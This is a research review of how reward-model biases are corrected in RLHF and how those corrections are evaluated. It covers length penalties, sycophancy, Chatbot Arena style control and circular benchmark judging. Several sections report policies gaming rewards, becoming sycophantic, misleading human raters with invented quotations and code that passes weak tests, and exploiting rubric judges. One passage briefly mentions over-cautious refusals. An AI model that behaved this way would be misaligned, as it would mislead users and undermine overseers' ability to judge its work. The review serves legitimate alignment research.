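| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Ranking of correct above wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

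The policies trained without a length penalty stayed close to the starting model on TriviaQA accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. The paper's explanation is that hedging adds words and the reward model already scores it lower, so under a length penalty, dropping a hedge raises the reward in two ways. A uniform rise in confidence can't explain the fall in the ranking measure, because raising every confidence rating by the same amount would not change how well the policy ranks its answers.

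The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points because accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by 4. Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution because both changed. A reader who considers the 4-point rise incidental would classify it as overcorrection instead. They did not test whether the penalised policies earned more reward by sounding confident. A positive result would be the most direct evidence that confidence had replaced length as a way to earn reward.

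The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52 at $\lambda = 8$, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. Accuracy therefore very probably fell, but the drop could be anywhere from a few points to more than 25. With 1,000 questions per policy, random variation in which questions were chosen would account for only about 3 points either way in one run. Most of the interval's width must come from differences between seeds, of which there were only four. At $\lambda = 4$, the changes in accuracy and confidence were borderline or not statistically significant.

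The penalty was also severe. At its highest level, it subtracted 0.08 points per token. With the KL coefficient of 0.02, the optimal policy would divide a response's odds by about 55 for each extra token. Average length fell by only 34 tokens, so the policies were still far from that optimum when training stopped. A gentler penalty, or one estimated from the scores, might shorten responses without the loss. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and it tests a fixed penalty rather than the more careful corrections researchers now propose.

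Other evidence makes the general mechanism plausible. In an automated audit of the same reward model, Wang and colleagues found that 10 of 17 candidate features raised its score while making responses worse according to a language model judge. These features included triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy won't necessarily learn to exploit them.

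Miao and colleagues saw a different side effect in 2025, when they trained Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek policies with a fixed length penalty and another reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalised policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and Miao and colleagues traced the remaining problem to over-cautious refusals. A length penalty could well encourage refusals, since they are short. But Miao and colleagues gave only examples and did not compare the number of refusals with that of an unpenalised policy, so the penalty may not have caused them.

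A length penalty might also increase sycophancy, because responses that agree with the user can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict in which Reddit users judged them to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, possibly because the starting model already abandoned 65 per cent of its correct answers under pressure.

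### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-64 selection to examine another way that corrections estimated from the scores can fail. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 responses to each AlpacaEval instruction and each GSM8K maths problem. For each of five reward models, they selected the highest-scoring response without correction, with Huang and colleagues' calibration, and with Fein and colleagues' projection, which removes a length direction from the activations.

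On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average absolute correlation between score and length across the five models from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

Both figures can be right because the pooled covariance has two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(r, L) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}(r, L \mid x)\big] + \text{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[L \mid x]\big)$$

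The first part describes responses to the same prompt. The second describes whether prompts with longer responses also have higher average scores. Calibration makes the sum roughly zero, but the two parts can still be nonzero and cancel each other.

Suppose the score rises by 0.2 points per 100 words among responses to the same prompt, and by 1 point per 100 words when comparing averages across prompts. If length varies equally within and between prompts, the pooled slope is 0.6. Subtracting it leaves a slope of −0.4 within prompts and +0.4 between them. The pooled correlation between length and score is now zero, but selection among responses to the same prompt now penalises length twice as strongly as it slightly favoured it before.

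This is close to what happened on AlpacaEval, where calibration changed the within-prompt correlation from positive to negative for three reward models. The table shows the correlations and the length-controlled win rate of each corrected model's choices against the uncorrected model's.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Calibrated | Projected | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, projected |
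|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

On GSM8K, calibration had the opposite effect. The within-prompt correlation ended up positive for all five models, and its average size rose from 0.076 to 0.096. Harder problems probably need longer solutions and get lower scores, so the pooled trend slopes downwards and subtracting it adds a bonus for length. Calibration lowered the accuracy of the Allen Institute model's choices from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent and changed the other four models' accuracy by less than a percentage point.

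Projection avoids this problem because it builds its direction from long and short responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, it moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five models and won more often than it lost for four of them. The gains were modest, at 1.5 to 4.4 points above an even split. The largest was for DeBERTa, which is the oldest model and has the strongest length bias. On GSM8K, DeBERTa gained 3.6 points and no other model changed by more than 0.2.

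A within-prompt correlation near zero doesn't guarantee better choices either. Projection brought the Allen Institute model's correlation almost exactly to zero but produced the worst win rate in the table. Calibration gave the smallest Skywork model the largest correlation in the table but still improved its choices slightly. This may be partly because length-controlled win rates still change somewhat with response length.

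The comparison isn't neutral, because three of the people who ran it also developed the projection method. Lamparth and colleagues used a single calibration setting for every reward model, as Huang and colleagues' original code does. But Huang and colleagues also provide a strength control for users to tune, and their own best RewardBench result came at about 1.4 times the strength that Lamparth and colleagues used. A stronger correction would probably have made most of the negative correlations on AlpacaEval worse, while a weaker one might have done better on both sets of prompts. Another option is to fit the calibration to each response's difference from its prompt's average, which is the quantity that matters for selection.

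### What the published tests leave out

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers on correcting rewards or preference training. They checked whether each paper measured how true reward and the other spurious features change in the optimised policy's responses. Together, these two measurements distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution.

| Finding | Papers |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
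| True reward rose, but other spurious features went largely unmeasured | 12 |
| No result that isolates the correction's effect on true reward | 13 |

The five papers with a fall are by Singhal, Park, Bu, Huang, Fein and their respective colleagues. A single bad setting was enough to put a paper in this group, so this isn't a failure rate of one in six. The paper by Bu and colleagues is included because of the length-balanced baseline, while ALBM itself counts among the gains. The papers by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues are included only because of the best-of-64 test, in which calibration did worse on two of five reward models and projection did worse on one.

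FiMi-RM, Crome, ODIN and RRM are all in the group of 12. Three papers in that group report response length or refusals for the trained policy, but none of the 30 papers measures the policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment. A gain on one benchmark also doesn't rule out a loss elsewhere. Testing the penalised GRPO policies on MMLU alone would have shown shorter responses and no loss of accuracy.

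The group of 13 includes DIR and a 2024 method by Papadatos and Freedman, who trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy in a reward model's activations and subtracted its output from the score. With one reward model, selecting from more responses made the chosen feedback on poems more sycophantic under the uncorrected score and less sycophantic under the corrected one. With another, selecting by the uncorrected score already reduced sycophancy, and the correction reduced it further. They did not measure the quality of the selected feedback.

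## What human raters and deployed systems show

Most of the win rates reported for corrected reward models come from comparisons judged by language models, which may share the biases under test. Human raters are the alternative, and most reward models are already trained on their choices. But in experiments that checked human judgements against carefully established answers, raters missed many errors, especially when a response sounded confident.

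### Errors that confident answers hide

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate responses from 1 to 5 and another group to check the same responses for ten kinds of error. The responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered them much less.

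The error checks also had problems. As an attention test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though being off-topic doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression influenced the other judgements.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the language models write more cautiously or more assertively. Crowdworkers, who could use Google and Wikipedia, again looked for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

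| Instruction to the language model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. There were five kinds of instruction, so each of the researchers' figures probably rests on about 60 responses. The difference between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent could therefore be chance, but the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent is far too large to be. However, the researchers knew what they expected to find, and they acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased.

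Assertiveness also correlated with the overall rating, at 0.68. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would tend to score assertive responses higher, and correcting it for length might not change that. The penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found in reward models may come partly from human raters.

### Agreement with the user

Human raters also prefer responses that agree with the user, though only slightly. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently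 among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose a response, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

Even a preference only 6 points above chance can matter after optimisation. A response that wins 56 per cent of comparisons has a Bradley-Terry reward lead of about 0.24. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply its odds relative to the other response by about 11.

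Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people can recognise false agreement. For each of 266 misconceptions, they showed crowdworkers two responses to a user who believed it. One response agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, mostly chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false agreement higher 45 per cent of the time.

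This was a severe test because the researchers used another reward model to pick each false response from 4,096 samples. The crowdworkers also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. The experiment therefore measures how well people detect a persuasive falsehood, not how much they like hearing their own opinions repeated.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the link between preference data and sycophancy in three datasets, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A correction that penalises all agreement would therefore remove some of what raters were right to reward, as happened when Fein and colleagues projected out an agreement direction.

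### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Training a policy for approval could make raters err more often, because the policy may learn to make the kinds of error they tend to miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program.

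For the reading task, one policy learned from a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments. Another learned from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two language models and vote for the better response. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the human raters checked code. People then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten to judge each program.

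| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, people judged its answers to the reading questions less accurately than chance. The trained policies invented more convincing quotations and statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests.

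Raters had little chance to check answers in the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so a rater would have to read over 1,200 words a minute to finish one in three minutes. The correct answers came from people with no time limit. Comparing the two groups is close to comparing rater preference with considered expert judgement, although these raters were paid extra for being right.

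A more serious criticism concerns the training setup. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. This left 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The reward models were not given the passages. Both the policy and the reward models therefore had little chance of learning which answers were correct, so the policy could improve mainly by sounding persuasive.

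The critics repeated the setting with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They then kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the gain therefore depended on the full passages. But even with the shortened passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the other changes mattered too.

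The critics did not repeat the human study, the task-specific setting or the programming experiment, where truncation affected about a third of the prompts. The raters in the original study did have the full passages, so their results are still evidence that a policy trained on a reward that doesn't track correctness can mislead raters, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such policies. A length correction wouldn't have helped in either case, because it can't supply a passage missing from the reward model's input.

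### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena also turns its users' votes into a public ranking of language models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operator tried to separate the effect of style from that of content. The ordinary ranking uses a Bradley-Terry model with one strength, $\beta$, for each language model. Style control adds a term for each style feature:

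$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big)$$

Here $z_s$ is the difference between the two responses on feature $s$, and $\gamma_s$ is how strongly the votes depend on it. The original features were length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold elements. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two counts, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500. It then normalises the result and ranks the models by $\beta$ alone.

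In the LMSYS regression of votes, the coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for the formatting features were between 0.019 and 0.031. If the normalised unit is one standard deviation, an advantage in length of one standard deviation would win 56 per cent of votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because responses with more lists tend to be longer. A reward correction that omits a correlated feature likewise attributes some of that feature's effect to the features it includes.

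*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a less restrictive method to find what raters prefer. A language model proposes written principles that might explain a set of preferences, and the paper then tests how many of the original choices a language model reproduces by following them. A principle that favours longer responses can reproduce more than half of the choices either because raters like length itself or because longer responses contain more of what they want.

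Controlling for style moved some models a long way in the 2024 ranking. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

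Claude 3 Opus ranked anywhere from 8th to 14th depending on which features were controlled. Llama 3.1 405B kept the same overall rank when both length and formatting were controlled and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially.

The operator, now called Arena, has since extended the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and a five-level measure of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also used reward models based on millions of user preferences to rank models since July 2026. Those reward models could exaggerate voters' taste for style, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with jargon.

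### Length and formatting that users want

A style-controlled ranking doesn't necessarily reflect true quality better, because style can make a response more useful. A cook may prefer numbered steps because they are easier to follow, and a student may need the longer explanation. Arena argues that understanding human preference is a critical part of evaluating systems designed for human use. If true quality means rater preference, the ordinary ranking measures it more directly, because voters judged the responses as the models wrote them.

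LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and may miss factors that affect both length and quality. Its example is a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Style control would then attribute part of the benefit of good reasoning to length. Arena similarly warns that positive sentiment may accompany better answers.

Refusals could distort the ranking in the other direction. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at votes between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks while Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short, so if Claude lost votes by refusing, the regression could wrongly attribute some of those losses to length and raise Claude's rank.

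LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. These could show whether changing a response's style wins votes, but not, by themselves, whether voters were right to prefer that style. If voters prefer errors that are stated assertively, that preference also still affects the ranking after controlling for length and formatting.

### Two releases in April 2025

Meta's Llama 4 release in April 2025 showed how developers can tune a model for a leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena's operator said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the publicly available version to the arena and changed its policies. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM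 Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, says that the leaderboard will include only models generally available to the public.

The episode is good evidence that a developer tuned a model to the preferences voters express. It doesn't show how much of the model's success came from style, because customisation can change content, tone and formatting together. Comparing the custom and public versions with style controlled would help, but any remaining difference could still come from features the regression omits.

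The other case is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

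OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

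OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no comparison in which only the thumbs-up signal changed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the sycophancy may have come from their combination, and we can't tell how much any one signal contributed. Still, the episode shows that user approval and a broad set of evaluations can both miss a serious fault.

Combining a corrected reward model with another signal could also undo the correction, even if the correction is sound. Suppose the reward model takes 1 point off a flattering response, while a signal based on user ratings adds 2. Flattery lowers the combined score by 0.4 points if their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but raises it by 0.2 points if the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives the same scores in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the change.

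## How to check a corrected reward without relying on it

Developers can test a correction by comparing policies trained with and without it. This comparison is reliable only if they have an independent measure of quality, meaning one whose errors the reward model doesn't share. If the measure and the reward model both overvalue confident answers, a policy that learns to sound confident will seem to improve.

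A test is circular when its measure of quality shares the errors it should detect. This can happen in four ways:

- The standard learned from the same preferences as the reward model, including their biases.
- The judge is a language model related to the reward model or the policy, and favours the same style.
- The metric applies the same correction as the method under test, so it can't reveal that the correction was wrong.
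- The human raters share the bias, because they like the spurious feature or miss the errors it hides.

### Using another reward model as the standard

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how quality changes as a policy is optimised. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and validate smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses against the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score.

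The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, it followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The number $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the gain disappears, so the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000.

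This design isolates the errors a reward model makes from limited data and capacity. Like Wen and colleagues' experiment with golden models, it can't detect errors that both models share. Suppose true quality is $q$, but the gold model learned from raters who overvalue length, so its score is $q + 0.5L$. A smaller model copies this score perfectly, and a correction then removes the length term. If quality and length are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1, and the KL coefficient is 1, training raises true quality by 1 point with or without the correction. The gold score rises by 1.25 points without the correction but only 1 point with it, so a perfect correction looks harmful when judged by the gold score.

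*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A larger gold model doesn't remove the problem, because the proxies still learn from its labels. Researchers could get around this by planting a bias themselves, for instance by flipping some of the gold model's labels to favour longer responses. The unaltered gold score would then stand in for true quality, and a good correction should bring the policy closer to it. But a planted bias may be easier to remove than a natural one.

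*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a variant with two language-model judges. Every 20 training steps, the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. The paper treats a growing gap between their scores as a sign of exploitation, and argues that a fixed bias in either judge can neither cause nor hide that growth. This is true if a judge scores every response half a point too high, but a judge that favors long responses adds more points as the policy's responses get longer. If both judges favor length equally, their scores rise together and the gap doesn't grow. A stable gap is therefore only weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, though a growing gap is still good evidence of a problem.

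### Length-controlled win rates

Many of the reported gains from length corrections are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, which come from a regression by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. It predicts the probability that GPT-4 Turbo will prefer the response of model $m$ to that of a baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\text{sd}(L_m - L_b)}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

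The $\theta$ terms represent each model's general strength. The middle term represents the effect of the length difference, and the tanh function makes this effect level off when the difference is large. The last term allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues get the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over the instructions.

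Adjusting for length makes the benchmark harder to manipulate. When one version of GPT-4 was told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. Another version's length-controlled rate still ranged from 21.6 to 33.8 per cent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 per cent. That range is wider than any of the four gains FiMi-RM made over an uncorrected reward, so a small gain could come from a change in length whose effect the regression didn't fully remove.

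The regression also needs both long and short responses from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a corrected policy never writes a long response, the regression has to extrapolate how the judge would have rated one. A developer could also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker responses to a few characters, and the regression attributed the resulting losses to length. The win rate rose from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent, or to 12.2 per cent with the safeguard they added.

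Even a perfect regression would be a circular test of a length correction, because both treat the effect of length as something to remove. Suppose a correction shortens responses so much that they lose 0.5 points of useful detail, but improves them by 0.2 points in other ways. A judge who correctly weighs both changes prefers the corrected policy's responses only 43 per cent of the time. If the regression attributes the lost 0.5 points to length, the length-controlled win rate is 55 per cent. This may explain why Shinoda and colleagues found that a length penalty raised length-controlled win rates and lowered ordinary ones.

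Dubois and colleagues validated the length adjustment against Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, it raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's and Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant. They acknowledge that Arena's voters may focus on surface features instead of factual accuracy. AlpacaEval's designers had originally left length uncontrolled because human raters showed similar biases in the data they analysed. Matching human votes is the right goal if true quality means rater preference, but it is circular as a test of correctness because raters can also miss errors in assertive responses.

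### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge from the same family as the policy's teacher can inflate the policy's results. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of responses. The three teachers then judged the students against one another.

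The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across its own teacher and the rival's. If each teacher gives its own student 62 per cent of the wins and the other student 38 per cent, the average is 50 per cent and the score is 24 per cent. The table shows averages over two benchmarks.

| Pair of teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
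|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The leakage score measures only how the judges differ, so the scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that those judges are fair. Two judges that both favour the GPT-4o style would also produce a score of zero. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses a better comparison. It takes a judge's preference for a related model, subtracts human raters' preference for that model, and then subtracts the same difference for six unrelated judges. The result is positive for most pairs and criteria, so this favouritism exceeds both human preferences and the preferences that language models share.

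Li, Sun and colleagues count a judge as related to the teacher if it is the same model, was trained from the teacher or on its output, or belongs to the same model family. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to rule out these connections. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) keeps the training judge separate from the evaluation judge, but states that its "leakage-free" design doesn't cover what the judges learned in pre-training.

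### Errors shared by unrelated judges

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement is to be expected even between unrelated models, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, when a judge and a policy share a mistake, the judge will mark it as correct.

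Adding more judges therefore helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Ten judges built from five open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so together they were about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. On one part of the benchmark, treating every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79 per cent of panels of 100 response pairs, compared with 52 per cent when counting each pair once.

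GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors correlated at 0.56. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent information, although these three had the highest majority-vote accuracy of the groups tested.

Some of the errors that the strong judges appear to share may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Suppose three judges make independent errors 4 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong. The judges will appear about 91 per cent accurate, with an error correlation of 0.51. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10 per cent of labels at random hardly changed the correlation for the ten open judges. But those judges were only about 63 per cent accurate, so label errors made up a much smaller share of their apparent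 mistakes.

Disagreement between judges doesn't show that they are independent. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that two judges disagreed on about 12 per cent of items and concludes that they were scoring independently. For right-or-wrong verdicts, independent judges who are each 94 per cent accurate would disagree about that often. But two judges who are each 90 per cent accurate would also disagree on 12 per cent of items if they were both wrong on 4 per cent, which is four times the rate expected from independent errors. Distinguishing these cases requires some items with trustworthy labels.

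Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built to make decisions, and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels. The paper lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible reason, so some of the models' shared errors may again be problems with the labels.

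### When strong judges apply an incomplete rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows what an outside panel can reveal and where it can still fail. The reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt, instead of a reward model trained on comparisons. During training, one language model checked which criteria each response met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later checked the same responses.

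Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 per cent on science prompts. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

The share could also have risen because real improvements had run out, so that most of the new credits were the training judge's random errors. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising sharply while the panel's levelled off, which fits exploitation better. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

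Even when the medical policy was trained with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel's preference depended on whether it used the rubrics. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy to its starting model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without them, the same three judges preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent. They rated the trained policy's responses as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content.

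Evaluating that policy with better judges but the same rubrics would have been circular, because the fault was in the rubrics. The judgements made without rubrics are not ground truth either. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may share weaknesses with the training judges, and they trained only one policy in each setting.

### Checkable answers

Correctness on questions with checkable answers is the most independent standard available. A program that compares a final number with the right one, or runs a piece of code, isn't affected by how long or confident the response is. The scores can still be wrong if the unit tests are weak or a language model does the grading. The choice of questions also matters, because Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty lowered accuracy on TriviaQA but left MMLU accuracy unchanged.

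Even perfect marking covers only part of what makes a response helpful. A correct diagnosis may be frightening or impossible for a patient to follow, and a correct proof may teach a student nothing. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of human preference such checks can capture by comparing predictors that could use only programs, predictors that could also use written criteria, and a model trained on the full text. Gaps between the three remained in every field, including maths and software. On the maths tasks, for example, predictors limited to programs and written criteria fell 8 to 26 per cent short of the full model.

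Some of the full model's advantage may come from preferences unrelated to quality. Still, given this result, checkable answers alone probably can't show that a correction improved ordinary conversation. They are more useful for detecting a bad correction, because a large rise in wrong answers outweighs any gain in style when users need correct ones.

### A test that a laboratory could run

Every measure is circular in some way, but a laboratory could combine several with different weaknesses. Before training, it would write down what it means by quality, which features it will measure and how large a change it will accept. Otherwise it could choose the most flattering result afterwards.

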